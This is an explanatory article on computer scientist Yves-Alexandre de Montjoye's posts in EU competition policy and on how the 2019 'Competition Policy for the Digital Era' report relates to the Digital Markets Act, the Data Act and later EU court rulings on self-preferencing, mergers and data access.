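# Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's role in EU digital competition and data protection policy

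## De Montjoye's posts in EU policy and the powers they carry

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye is a Belgian computer scientist and a professor at Imperial College London. He has worked for the European Commission, first as an outside adviser to two commissioners and now as a member of staff. He specialises in computational privacy, which includes the study of how much records reveal about people after their names have been removed. He studied engineering and applied mathematics in Belgium and France and received his doctorate from MIT in 2015, according to his Imperial staff biography, *Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye*. Nearly all the publications listed there concern privacy and the security of data or AI models. Only one is clearly about competition, a 2023 article with Rocher and Tournier on collusion in algorithmic markets. His background is unusual in competition policy, where lawyers and economists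 have mostly done the work.

A special adviser is an outside expert who advises a European commissioner but has no power to make decisions. The Directorate-General for Competition (DG COMP) is the Commission department that enforces EU competition law.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2018 | Competition Commissioner Margrethe Vestager announces three special advisers, de Montjoye among them |
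| 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2019 | He serves as special adviser to Vestager |
| 4 April 2019 | The Commission publishes the advisers' report, "Competition Policy for the Digital Era" |
| Within Didier Reynders's term as justice commissioner (2019 to 2024) | He serves as special adviser to Reynders on AI and data protection |
| 20 May to 20 June 2025 | The Commission advertises the post of Chief Technology Officer in DG COMP |
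| 16 October 2025 | The Commission announces that de Montjoye will fill it |
| 1 September 2026 | He appears as Chief Technology Officer in DG COMP's organisation chart |

Alongside the Reynders post he was an expert at the Belgian data protection authority, on the Belgian parliament's appointment.

### Competition law and data protection law

These posts straddle two branches of EU law that have different purposes and, for the most part, different enforcers.

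The older competition rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids a firm to abuse a dominant market position. Dominance itself is lawful. The Commission has to define a market, show that the firm dominates it and prove that it abused that position, which can take years in large technology cases.

The 2022 Digital Markets Act (DMA) removes most of that work for the largest digital platforms. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper", based mainly on its size and number of users. The company must then comply with a fixed list of duties, and the Commission does not have to prove abuse. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, rank its own products more favourably than rivals' products on its platform. The Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

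The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, began to apply in May 2018, a few weeks into de Montjoye's first mandate. An organisation needs a legal ground, such as consent, to use data about an identifiable person, and that person has rights over the data, including the right to obtain a copy. National authorities, rather than the Commission, do most of the enforcing. The law does not cover data that nobody could reasonably link to an identifiable person, so its scope depends on how hard such linking is.

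Competition and data protection policy can conflict. An order to share data with competitors may open up a market, but it also gives more companies access to personal data. *EU Tech Rules Pit Privacy Against Competition* (Bologa, 2026) describes the EU's efforts to open technology markets as colliding with its strong privacy protections. An expert in how data can leak is useful to the departments on both sides.

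### What a special adviser can do

The most thorough account of the special adviser role comes from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions. In May 2016, about two years before de Montjoye's first appointment, she opened an inquiry into special advisers and inspected the Commission's files on every appointment made in 2015 and 2016. The Commission had roughly 50 special advisers at a time. A typical contract covered 10 to 40 working days over a year, and most advisers kept their jobs elsewhere. The European Commission (2026) now puts the average at around 25 days a year. Some advisers are unpaid, while others receive a daily fee tied to the salary of a middle-ranking official.

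The commissioner who wants the advice starts the appointment process. The commissioner's private office sends the human resources department a signed declaration from the candidate that no conflict of interest exists, a list of the candidate's other activities, and an assurance signed by the commissioner or the head of that office. Human resources checks the papers, and the full college of commissioners makes the final decision. The Ombudsman thought the Commission relied too heavily on what candidates reported about themselves, but she also considered that an academic with few commercial ties was unlikely to have a conflict of interest merely because they worked in the field they advised on.

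Special advisers have no formal power. The Ombudsman noted that they only give advice and, unlike some other EU staff, cannot take decisions. But she expected their advice to be "particularly influential" because they have direct access to commissioners and may see confidential documents. She inferred this influence from their access. Her inquiry dealt with conflicts of interest and transparency, and she did not trace what happened to any piece of advice.

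### The Vestager mandate, 2018 to 2019

Vestager announced the three appointments on 28 March 2018, as European Interest reported. The mandate ran from 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2019. According to CPI's *EU Vestager creates digital markets advisory panel*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, Vestager wanted the advisers' views on which coming digital changes would most affect markets and consumers, and what those changes meant for competition policy.

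That is a broad question, with no reference to a particular company, open case or draft law. The Commission did not propose the DMA until December 2020, so the advisers had no legislative text to draft or correct. The panel's task was to think ahead about how competition policy should adapt.

Vestager chose one expert each from law, economics and technology, as Lexxion's *Vestager Picks CoRe Board Member for Special Adviser* reported. Heike Schweitzer was a professor of law at the Humboldt University of Berlin, Jacques Crémer was a professor of economics at the Toulouse School of Economics, and de Montjoye, then an assistant professor, was the technology expert. De Montjoye's post was part-time, and he continued to teach and do research at Imperial throughout, according to Rutland's article for the college, *Europe's competition chief appoints Imperial academic as top adviser*. Vestager told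 the college that she had chosen the three for their qualifications, experience and "varied profiles".

The Commission published "Competition Policy for the Digital Era" (the 2019 report) on 4 April 2019, four days after the mandate ended (Matsumiya, 2020). The report covers the power of large platforms, access to data, and mergers. Rutland writes in *Don't break up digital giants, force them to give users data access* that Vestager, speaking at a conference in Bucharest that week, called it "full of important insights" and praised its ideas on how competition policy could respond. Commissioners usually praise the reports they commission, and her remarks did not commit the Commission to anything.

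Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer state that they "bear equal responsibility for the report" of 2019. In principle, each therefore answers for every position in it, so de Montjoye, a computer scientist, answers for the passages on mergers as well as those on data. No published record shows who drafted which chapter. When the report was published, de Montjoye said in Rutland's article that he was grateful to have "contributed my expertise", and that the recommendations could help consumers to have a choice and to be "in control when using data-powered services online". The emphasis on control over data fits his field, and he may well have shaped the pages on data more than others, but he spoke of the recommendations as ones that "we" make.

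The report is not a position of the Commission either. It carries the standard notice that its views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the Commission's official opinion. The notice is accurate, since the Commission paid for the advice and published it but remained free to ignore it.

### Chief Technology Officer of DG COMP

The European Commission advertised his present job on 19 May 2025 in the vacancy notice *Chief Technology Officer in DG COMP* (2025), with applications open until 20 June. It graded the post AD14, a normal grade for a director and two grades below the top of the administrative scale. The successful candidate would be a temporary agent, a staff member on a fixed-term contract rather than a permanent official.

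The Commission announced its choice on 16 October 2025. *Former commission adviser to head up EU antitrust watchdog's technology office* (MLex, 2025), a regulatory news service's summary of the official statement, describes de Montjoye as a professor of applied mathematics and computer science who leads Imperial's AI Security and Privacy Lab. His start date was still undecided then, and the actual date has not been found. He was in post by 1 September 2026, since he is listed in the organisation chart that took effect that day (European Commission, 2026).

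The fullest public description of the Chief Technology Officer's job at DG COMP is in the European Commission's *Make a Difference* (2026), a notice seeking a secretary for the officer, with a deadline of 17 March 2026. The notice does not name the officer, whom it also calls "the Director", but it uses the pronoun "he", which may mean that de Montjoye had already arrived or may only be a drafting habit.

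In that description, the Chief Technology Officer advises the competition commissioner and the director-general, the department's most senior official, on technology. He also guides the department's data-related and digital projects and oversees a unit known as CTO.1. In the September 2026 chart, this unit is called "Data Analysis & Technology" and has its own head, Penelope Papandropoulos.

Most of the unit's work serves investigations that other people run:

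- It helps to prepare inspections by gathering intelligence, and gives forensic support while they take place. In an inspection, officials arrive at a company's premises unannounced, then copy and search its files, including what is on its computers and phones.
- It runs what lawyers call eDiscovery, the use of software to search and sort very large sets of documents. A company under investigation or seeking approval for a merger can hand over far more material than a case team could read.
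- It gives technical advice in individual cases. The notice contains no examples, but a case team examining a search engine or an app store might need someone to explain how a ranking system works, or to check a company's assertion that a change is technically impossible.

This support covers cartels, antitrust (including Article 102), mergers, the DMA and the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 law that lets the Commission act against companies whose subsidies from non-EU governments distort competition in the EU. The notice does not list State aid control, which deals with subsidies from EU governments and is a large part of DG COMP's work.

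A separate directorate under Alberto Bacchiega, with three units, brings the department's cases against digital platforms. Lucia Bonova heads one of the units, which is responsible for both implementing the DMA and enforcing antitrust law against digital platforms, according to her biography in *Speaker details* from a 2026 International Bar Association conference. De Montjoye is not in that chain of command. His closest counterpart in the chart is the Chief Economist, Emanuele Tarantino, who also leads a team of in-house specialists and does not run cases. The Commission as a body makes formal decisions, such as a finding that a company has broken Article 102 or the DMA.

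The office he inherited was also already using AI. In July 2025, after applications had closed and three months before the Commission announced his name, Calaresu (2025), a team leader in the technology office, spoke about this work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The uses described in the speaking notes include monitoring markets, finding leads for investigations and a joint effort with national competition authorities to detect bid rigging, where supposed rivals secretly agree who will win a contract. Calaresu also described three difficulties. The first two were a focus on easy gains with no strategy for deploying AI, and the risk that investigators would lose their core skills. The third was how to understand and audit the AI systems that companies use, which is fairly close to de Montjoye's own research. If DG COMP announces a new AI tool for detecting cartels, the fact that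 he leads the office will not be enough to show that the tool was his idea.

Unlike a special adviser, the Chief Technology Officer has staff, a continuing job and a regular part in the department's work. A special adviser spends perhaps 25 days a year on a question that a commissioner has set, while the Chief Technology Officer can help plan an inspection and stay involved through to reading the documents it produces. In practice, one person cannot hold both posts, because the Commission's rules, as the Ombudsman set them out, bar a special adviser from having any other contract with the Commission. De Montjoye is therefore not on the Commission's 2026 list of special advisers.

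His influence over individual cases has probably grown, but it has become harder to observe. His advice in 2018 and 2019 resulted in a public document with his name on the cover, whereas advice from the technology office goes to officials and into case files, most of which stay confidential. There is no known speech, article or interview by de Montjoye as Chief Technology Officer, and no known source connects him with a particular enforcement decision.

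## The 2019 report on platforms and mergers, and the rules that followed

Crémer, de Montjoye and Schweitzer began their 2019 report by describing three economic features of digital markets that favour companies that are already large. They then asked what those features mean for competition law.

### Why incumbents are hard to dislodge

Digital services have extreme returns to scale. Building a search engine costs a great deal, but serving one more user costs almost nothing. A newcomer with a tenth of the users may have to spend about as much on development, with far less revenue to cover it. Car factories have economies of scale too, but the advisers thought the difference in degree was large enough to matter.

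Network effects make it even harder for a newcomer to compete. A messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it, so a better app is of little use to someone whose friends all use the old one. Even a better or cheaper newcomer has to get many people to switch at about the same time.

The third advantage is data. A company with many users learns a lot about what they want and can use that knowledge to improve its service or enter a neighbouring market. Over time it may build an "ecosystem", a set of linked services that users find hard to leave.

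The advisers concluded that experience shows large digital incumbents are very difficult to dislodge. They also conceded that there was little empirical evidence of how much this reduces efficiency.

### Shifting the burden of proof

A competition authority can err by banning useful conduct or by tolerating harmful conduct. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor in Chicago, argued in *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) that the first error is usually worse, because a mistaken ban can last for decades, whereas a monopolist's high profits attract rivals who eventually undo the harm. His argument depends on rivals being able to enter the market. If network effects and data keep them out, competition does not correct the authority's mistake, and tolerating harmful conduct does more damage.

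Let H be the harm from allowing harmful conduct, B the benefit lost by banning useful conduct, and p the probability that the conduct is harmful. A ban is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, or when p is greater than B / (B + H). The authority should therefore be more than 50 per cent sure that the conduct is harmful if H and B are equal, but only more than 25 per cent sure if H is three times B.

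The advisers proposed that, in highly concentrated markets with strong network effects and high barriers to entry, authorities should lean towards prohibition and the incumbent should have to show that its conduct is good for competition. They did not suggest percentages, and they would have applied this approach even where nobody could measure the harm to consumers precisely. EU law already requires a dominant company to prove any justification it offers, but only after the authority has proved its own case. The proposal would have required the company to provide its proof earlier.

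The advisers did not seek to change the goals of competition law. They thought the EU treaty rules, including Article 102, were still a sound and flexible basis for protecting consumers. The law firm Skadden (2019) nonetheless read the report as a departure from established ideas of consumer welfare, market definition and market power. That is a fair description of the report's methods, since the advisers wanted authorities to spend less effort on drawing exact market boundaries and more on explaining how a practice does harm. But they still judged whether a practice was acceptable by the interests of consumers.

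The advisers also rejected regulating the whole sector like a utility, with a regulator supervising companies continuously. They considered this too rigid for businesses that differ widely and change quickly. Competition law works case by case, so an authority can learn as it goes. The advisers accepted, however, that narrower regulation might be necessary for particular problems.

### Best-price clauses, exclusivity and self-preferencing

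A best-price clause stops a seller from offering a lower price elsewhere. A hotel that lists rooms on a booking site, for example, may have to promise that no rival site will get a better rate. Where platforms compete vigorously, the advisers thought it could be enough to ban clauses that cover rival platforms, while letting a platform forbid lower prices on the hotel's own website. But the hotel's website may be the only remaining source of competitive pressure if competition between platforms is weak, so they thought authorities should then consider banning that restriction too.

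*Competition Policy for the Digital Era* was stricter about obstacles to multi-homing, the use of several platforms at once. If drivers can take jobs from two ride-hailing apps, the smaller app has a chance to grow. The report argued that a dominant platform that hinders multi-homing should have to justify doing so on efficiency grounds.

The DMA bans gatekeepers' best-price clauses outright, whether the lower price appears on a rival platform or on the seller's own website. The Commission's 2020 proposal covered only rival platforms, and the ban was extended to sellers' own websites during the legislative process. The final rule therefore goes beyond the 2019 report's conditional position. The DMA also prohibits gatekeepers from restricting users from switching between apps and services accessed through their platforms.

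Self-preferencing is a platform's favouring of its own products over those of rivals that use the platform. The advisers did not regard it as unlawful in itself. A supermarket that puts its own brand at eye level, for example, may leave customers better off. But the advisers argued that a dominant platform also acts as a kind of regulator, because it sets the rules for the businesses that compete on it. Where entry barriers are particularly high and the platform is an especially important intermediary, they wanted the platform to prove that its self-preferencing has no long-run exclusionary effect.

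### One marketplace under three tests

Suppose a dominant online marketplace sells its own kettle and always shows it first in searches for kettles, above competing sellers' kettles that are cheaper and have better reviews.

Under an ordinary Article 102 effects test, the Commission has to define the market, prove dominance, and show that the ranking falls outside normal competition and is at least capable of shutting out rivals. That might require evidence that shoppers rarely scroll down, that rival sellers lost sales when the ranking changed, and that those sellers have no other good way to reach customers. The marketplace can try to justify the ranking, and it wins if the evidence of exclusion is inconclusive.

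Under the 2019 report's test, the Commission must still prove that the marketplace is dominant and an important intermediary, and that entry barriers are high. The marketplace must then prove that its ranking will not exclude rivals in the long run, for example with an experiment showing that other sellers' sales held up. If the evidence is inconclusive, the marketplace loses. Long-run effects are hard to establish either way, so this rule could decide many cases.

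DMA Article 6(5) applies regardless of effects. Once the Commission has designated the marketplace as a gatekeeper's service, the gatekeeper may not rank its own kettle more favourably than similar kettles from other sellers. The kettle may still come first if fair criteria, applied equally to everyone, put it there. But the gatekeeper cannot justify favouring it by arguing that rivals suffered no harm or that customers liked the result. The DMA does require gatekeepers to demonstrate their compliance, which faintly resembles the advisers' shift in the burden of proof, but they have to demonstrate equal treatment, not the effects of their conduct.

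### What the courts and the Commission did

The most important later judgment on self-preferencing came from the EU's Court of Justice on 10 September 2024, in the Google Shopping case. The Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for showing its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting competing services. The Court upheld the decision but said that a dominant company does not automatically break Article 102 by favouring its own products. Google lost because its search engine was a crucial source of visitors, users concentrated on the first few results, and rivals could not effectively replace the traffic they lost.

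The judges agreed with the advisers that self-preferencing is not unlawful in itself, but they did not adopt the shift in the burden of proof. The Commission still had to prove potential exclusionary effects, although it did not always have to reconstruct what would have happened without the conduct. The Commission did not adopt the shift in its August 2024 draft guidelines on exclusionary abuses either. It proposed to presume harm for some practices, such as certain exclusivity deals, but not for self-preferencing.

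The Google Shopping decision also came almost a year before Vestager appointed her advisers. The Commission was already treating some self-preferencing as an abuse, so the idea did not start with the 2019 report.

The European Commission also ruled against Google under the newer rule, Article 6(5). In *Case DMA.100193* (2026), decided on 23 July 2026, it found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had ranked its own services more favourably in Google Search, including price comparison, flights, trains and lodging. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, the fine was €460 million, or 0.13 per cent of Alphabet's turnover. The order covers nine services, but the finding does not extend to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results.

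In the Shopping case, the Commission took more than six years after opening its investigation to reach a decision about one service. The DMA case took 28 months and covered nine services. The comparison somewhat overstates the DMA's advantage, because by 2024 officials already knew a good deal about Google's rankings. Even so, a fixed rule seems to have led to a faster decision than an effects test probably would have, whichever side had the burden of proof.

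### Purchases of start-ups

Large platforms buy many young companies, some of which might have grown into rivals. The Commission reviews a merger automatically only if the companies' turnover is high enough, and a start-up with millions of users may have hardly any. When Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014, the deal fell below the EU thresholds. The Commission reviewed it only because Facebook asked for a single EU review instead of several national ones.

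For purchases by a company with a strong ecosystem, the advisers proposed that the Commission ask four questions:

1. Does the buyer benefit from barriers to entry linked to network effects or its use of data?
2. Is the start-up an actual or potential competitive constraint within the buyer's wider technological or user space?
3. Would removing that constraint increase the buyer's market power there, notably by raising barriers to entry?
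4. If so, do efficiencies justify the merger?

The second question matters most. A traditional analysis looks for products that compete today. A photo-sharing app may not compete with a social network in that sense, but users who tire of the network might still move to it. The advisers wanted the Commission to consider that possibility and to make the companies prove any efficiencies that outweighed the harm.

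However, the advisers thought it was too early to change the thresholds that determine which deals the Commission reviews. Germany and Austria had introduced thresholds in 2017 based on the price of a deal, and the advisers wanted to see how those worked first. EU countries could also refer individual mergers to the Commission.

The Commission soon relied much more on referrals. Vestager announced in 2020 that it would begin accepting referrals of deals that national authorities had no power to review, and guidance followed in 2021. The main test was the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, which developed blood tests for cancer and had no turnover in the EU. The Commission took the case on referral and prohibited the deal in 2022. But on 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had lacked the power to review the deal, because a country cannot refer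 a merger that its own law does not allow it to examine.

The judgment weakens the 2019 report's case for waiting, which relied partly on referrals, because the Court ruled out their broadest use. Some countries can still refer deals below their own thresholds because their laws let them call in such deals. The DMA also obliges gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned purchases in the digital sector, including those too small for an EU review, but this duty does not itself give the Commission the power to block them.

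The European Commission has since replaced its 2004 and 2008 guidelines for assessing mergers. It published a draft on 30 April 2026 and took comments until 26 June. It adopted the final version on 7 December, as reported in The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026), for mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The new guidelines contain the Commission's first guidance on "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a product that a rival is developing.

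This only partly overlaps with the advisers' concern. They had noted that a digital platform often keeps the start-up's product running and absorbs it into its ecosystem. WhatsApp, for example, still exists under the same owner as Facebook. Guidance about buyers who close products down would not by itself address such a purchase.

Accounts of the new guidelines also differ on whether they make merger control stricter or looser. The Brussels Times emphasised closer scrutiny, while Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026) described a relaxation intended to help create "European champions". MLex (2026) reported that Anthony Whelan, the head of DG COMP, had said in June that the draft would "not make anything possible that was not previously possible". According to the law firm Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* (2026), the draft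 left the legal test for mergers unchanged. The turnover thresholds are in the Merger Regulation, which guidelines cannot amend, and the EU's position on them is roughly what it was when the advisers reported in 2019.

### Objections from both sides

The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by a technology trade association, gave industry's view of the 2019 report in a post titled *Crémer Report on Competition for the Digital Era Misses the Mark*. The most serious objection industry could make is that the advisers wanted to presume against some conduct by dominant platforms while conceding that economists had little evidence of the harm that entrenched incumbents cause. It is also very difficult to prove that a practice will have no harmful effect in the long run, so a platform might drop a feature that customers like.

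The reply is that the evidence is missing partly because of the problem itself. Nobody can measure the quality of a rival service that never got started, and the platform holds most of the data on how its own ranking affects sellers. The advisers also limited the shift to markets with high barriers to entry. This is a good argument for making platforms hand over data and explain themselves. It is less convincing as a reason for platforms to lose whenever the evidence is unclear, because that depends on whether wrongly allowing a practice does more harm than wrongly banning it. The advisers inferred this from the structure of the markets and did not measure it.

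Companies also had a more practical complaint. The law firm CMS's *European Commission publishes report on competition policy for the digital era* found many interesting ideas on data but not enough clear guidance for businesses, which had to keep operating in legal uncertainty. The advisers had said that the report was not meant to be "the final word". That is reasonable for a discussion document, but of little use to a company that must soon decide how to design its search results.

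Other experts wanted to go further. A panel led by the Harvard economist Jason Furman had published a report for the UK government a month earlier, as Rutland noted. It recommended a digital markets unit that would enforce a code of conduct for platforms with "strategic market status". Later in 2019, a committee of scholars convened by the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago proposed a specialist digital regulator for the United States. Both groups doubted that competition cases alone could keep up with digital markets, where a case won after seven years may come too late to save the companies it was meant to protect.

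The advisers defended case-by-case enforcement as more flexible, since a case can address whatever a company has actually done, while a list of duties written for today's platforms may fit later ones badly. The 2026 Google finding does not cover AI Overviews, which may prove to be an early example of that difficulty. On speed, however, the Google cases support the Furman and Stigler reports, and EU legislators chose fixed duties.

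### Traces in the DMA's paperwork

When the 2019 report came out, a law firm predicted in a note on JD Supra that it would probably influence the Commission's laws and enforcement in the longer term. Vestager praised the report that week, which suggested the same. Better evidence of its influence came on 15 December 2020, when the Commission proposed the DMA.

Officials quoted the 2019 report in the opening pages of the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which set out the case for the new law. They cited its statement that features of digital competition make market power "sticky", and the advisers' concern that such power would be hard to challenge. A few pages later they explained that a newcomer must persuade enough users to "coordinate their migration" to its service, a phrase the advisers had used in 2019. The idea is much older than either document, but the wording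 suggests that someone drafting the assessment had the report in front of them.

In the DMA impact assessment, officials wrongly cited the report as "Digital policy for the digital era" and dated it 2018. Both errors also appear on the European Commission's web page *Research that supported DMA Impact assessment*, which lists the report alongside Furman's and Stigler's. Officials also wrote in the assessment that the Commission set up its Observatory on the Online Platform Economy to study issues the special advisers had raised, but the Commission had created the Observatory's expert group in April 2018, almost a year before the report appeared.

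The officials quoted the special advisers to support the diagnosis that large platforms are hard to challenge. For calls for a new regulatory framework, they cited Furman, Stigler, the Australian competition authority and a US congressional report. They also repeated the Commission's statement from February 2020 that competition policy alone could not address every systemic problem in the platform economy. The advisers had been more confident in competition law. The citations are therefore good evidence that the advisers' report helped the Commission describe the problem, but much weaker evidence that it led to the DMA's solution.

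That solution also had a nearer source. While advising Vestager, Schweitzer was one of the three chairs of a German government commission on "Competition Law 4.0", of which de Montjoye was not a member. *A New Competition Framework for the Digital Economy* (Schallbruch, Schweitzer and Wambach, 2019), written by the three chairs, describes its work. In September 2019 the German commission recommended an EU regulation with specific rules of conduct for large dominant platforms, including a ban on self-preferencing without an objective justification. This recommendation is closer to the DMA than anything in the special advisers' report. Schweitzer also wrote one of the expert studies that the European Commission ordered in 2020 for its proposed "New Competition Tool", which it later merged into the DMA. Of the three advisers, she has the clearest documented path from the 2019 report to the legislation.

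## The 2019 report on access to data, portability and interoperability

The data chapter of the 2019 report covers when a company should have to share its data with its users or with other companies. The advisers thought the answer depended on the kind of data, how many people or machines it described, and what the company asking for it planned to do with it, and they did not want a general right of access.

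### Volunteered, observed and inferred data

The advisers sorted data by how a company gets it. People volunteer some of it, such as a name, a photo or a restaurant review. A company gets observed data by recording what people or machines do, such as the links someone clicks or the temperature inside an engine. It gets inferred data by analysing volunteered and observed data, as when a lender calculates a credit score.

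A rival can replace volunteered data by asking the same people for it, though this is inconvenient. It can usually draw its own inferences too if it has the underlying records. Observed data is harder to replace because a company can only record behaviour as it happens. A new search engine, for example, cannot ask people which result they clicked last March. It has to wait until they click on its own results, and few people will use it until those results are good.

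Observed data also goes out of date. A copy of someone's listening history helps a rival music service today, but much less in a year if the person keeps using the old service. This is why the advisers paid so much attention to continuous access.

### Four kinds of portability and interoperability

The advisers distinguished between the different things people often call "interoperability". They also distinguished all of these from data portability, which is a user's ability to take a copy of their data from one service to another.

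| Term | Benefit | Cost | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Users can switch without starting again | A download tool and a usable format | An impostor may obtain the whole copy |
| Protocol interoperability: a complementary product works with a platform, as an app does with an operating system | Other companies can offer add-ons | The platform has to maintain a technical interface | Outside software gains a way into the system |
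| Data interoperability: continuous, possibly real-time access to a user's data for services that the user has authorised | Users can combine services or use several at once | A permanent connection, with checks on who is using it | A careless or dishonest service can leak data for as long as it is connected |
| Full protocol interoperability: competing services work with each other, as telephone networks do | A small service's users can reach a large service's users | Competitors have to agree on common standards | A message is only as safe as the weaker of the two services |

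The GDPR already gave people a right to data portability, but the right was designed for occasional copies, and a company normally has a month to respond. Data protection authorities read it as covering volunteered and observed data, but not inferred data.

The advisers were most enthusiastic about data interoperability. Rutland reported that they called it a possible "attractive and efficient alternative" to breaking up large companies, which Elizabeth Warren was then campaigning for in the United States. A user could let a new service read their data on the old one, while the large company kept whatever efficiency it gained from running its services together. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, had shown the danger of giving outsiders access to data. An outside developer's quiz app had used Facebook's interface to collect data about tens of millions of people, most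 of whom had never used the app.

The advisers were more cautious about full protocol interoperability. It directly counters network effects, but they thought it could hold back innovation. If one messaging service invents a new feature, the feature may not work across services until the others support it, and companies that must agree on a standard have less room to differ.

### One aircraft, a whole fleet and an unrelated algorithm

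The advisers distinguished three situations in which a company might ask for data. All three can arise when an aircraft manufacturer collects sensor data from every aircraft it has sold and also sells maintenance.

An airline hires an independent firm to maintain one of its aircraft, and the firm asks the manufacturer for the aircraft's sensor data. The airline generated the data and wants the firm to have it. The airline cannot easily change manufacturer after buying the aircraft, so a refusal may leave it with only one possible maintenance supplier. The case for access is strong here, and data interoperability is the natural remedy.

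Next, the firm wants to predict when a pump will fail. If a pump fails once in 50,000 flying hours and an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, one aircraft will have a failure about every 17 years, while a fleet of 500 will have 30 a year. The firm therefore needs data from all aircraft of the type, but most of them belong to other airlines, which have not agreed to share it and may not want outsiders to see how they operate. The advisers thought access might still be justified if the firm could not compete without it. Someone would have to settle the price, the format and the protection of confidential details. A competition authority can do this if requests are fairly standard and conditions are stable. If access has to be continuous, the advisers thought regulation might be necessary, sometimes for a particular sector.

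Finally, a software company asks for the fleet data to train a weather-forecasting algorithm. The manufacturer does not sell forecasts and gains nothing by keeping the company out of that business. The company may also be able to use other data. The advisers considered Article 102 poorly suited to most requests like this, since the manufacturer's market power may have no connection to the market for forecasts. They preferred to see whether companies would trade such data voluntarily, with legislation as the alternative if they did not.

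### Essential facilities and indispensability

EU competition law already had a test for refusals to share, the essential facilities doctrine. The leading judgment, *Bronner* (1998), concerned an Austrian newspaper publisher that wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, it had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The test is strict because companies may stop building delivery networks if their rivals can demand to use them.

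Unlike a delivery network, the same records can be used by any number of companies at once, and a company often collects observed data as a by-product of a service it would have provided anyway. Sharing data may therefore do less damage to investment, although this argument is weaker when a company has paid heavily to collect it, as with an aircraft manufacturer that bought thousands of sensors. Sharing data can also affect the privacy rights of the people it describes, a problem that does not arise with a delivery network. The advisers concluded that authorities should weigh the interests on both sides and not simply apply the old test to data.

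The report nevertheless kept the requirement that access to data be indispensable for competing. Without that requirement, any company that would find a dominant firm's data useful could demand a copy.

The Court of Justice has since relaxed the requirement for some platforms. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen, work with an app from the energy company Enel X that helped drivers find and book charging points. The Italian competition authority fined Google €102 million in 2021. On 25 February 2025 the Court held that such a refusal can be an abuse even if the platform is not indispensable to the app. It is enough that the dominant company developed the platform for others to use as well, and that access would make the app more attractive to consumers. The company can still refuse if access is technically impossible or would endanger the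 platform's security.

The judgment goes beyond the advisers' position on data, but it concerns protocol interoperability. A manufacturer that collects sensor data only for its own use has not opened a platform to others, so it could probably still rely on *Bronner*.

### Market power and consent

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given. The advisers argued that a company's market power should affect whether consent meets that test. Someone who dislikes the terms of one photo-printing site can choose another, but someone whose friends are all on one social network may click "agree" to avoid losing touch with them. The advisers thought market power should also affect what companies must do to make data portable. Most companies might only have to offer a basic download of a user's data, while a dominant company whose users find it hard to leave might have to offer more.

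On 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice came close to the advisers' view of consent in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Bologa recounts that the case began with a 2019 ruling by Germany's competition authority that Meta, then called Facebook, had abused its dominant position by combining data from its different services and from other websites. The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR when it assesses an abuse, if it cooperates with the data protection authorities. It also held that dominance does not by itself make consent invalid but is an important factor, and that the company has to prove that users consented freely. Users must be able to refuse data uses that the service does not need and still use the service. The company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses.

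The German authority had ruled in February 2019, two months before the report came out, and the GDPR already contained a warning about consent where there is a clear imbalance between the parties. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the judges followed the advisers.

The Android Auto and Meta judgments leave dominant companies with less freedom over data and access than they had in 2019. Under both judgments, an authority must still prove dominance and abuse, which the legislation on data does not require.

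### What became law

| Law | Main duty | Comparison with the 2019 report |
|---|---|---|
| DMA Article 6(9) | Gatekeepers must give users, and services authorised by them, free, continuous and real-time access to the users' data | Very close to data interoperability, but no one has to show that users are locked in |
| DMA Article 6(10) | Gatekeepers must give businesses on their platforms similar access to data that the businesses and their customers generate there; customers must consent before personal data is shared | Extends the idea of access to one's own data, again without a case-by-case assessment |
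| DMA Article 6(11) | A gatekeeper's search engine must offer rivals anonymised search data on fair terms | Goes further, because direct competitors receive data from all users without proving that it is indispensable |
| DMA Article 7 | Gatekeepers' messaging apps must work with competing apps that ask | Goes further, since the advisers were wary of full protocol interoperability |
| Data Act | Companies that hold data from connected products must share it with the product's user and with companies the user chooses | Applies without dominance, but gives no right to other users' data |

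Article 6(9) of the DMA is the closest match. The advisers had said that continuous access might require regulation, so on this point the DMA does not contradict their general preference for competition law. It is stricter than their proposal because it applies the duty to every gatekeeper. According to the European Commission, there were seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025, with 23 services between them.

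The Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, applies to a much wider range of companies. It covers cars, tractors, household appliances and aircraft, and exempts only small manufacturers from most of the sharing duties. In the maintenance example, the airline can now require the manufacturer to share data from the airline's own aircraft with the maintenance firm, whether or not the manufacturer is dominant. The maintenance firm can get data on the whole fleet only by persuading the other airlines to do the same. The weather company can get data in the same way, since the Act lets a user share data for almost any agreed purpose other than building a competing product. Access therefore depends on the user's permission, whereas the advisers had made it depend on whether the data was indispensable. Gatekeepers cannot receive data in this way.

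### Messaging, watches and AI assistants

Article 7 of the Digital Markets Act has produced little competition so far. Gatekeepers had to open one-to-one messages to other services first, with group chats due two years after designation and calls after four. WhatsApp began connecting with two small apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, in Europe in November 2025. Signal and Threema, which sell themselves on privacy, said in 2024 that they did not want to connect because they worried about lowering their own standards. The duty does not cover social networks, where network effects are just as strong.

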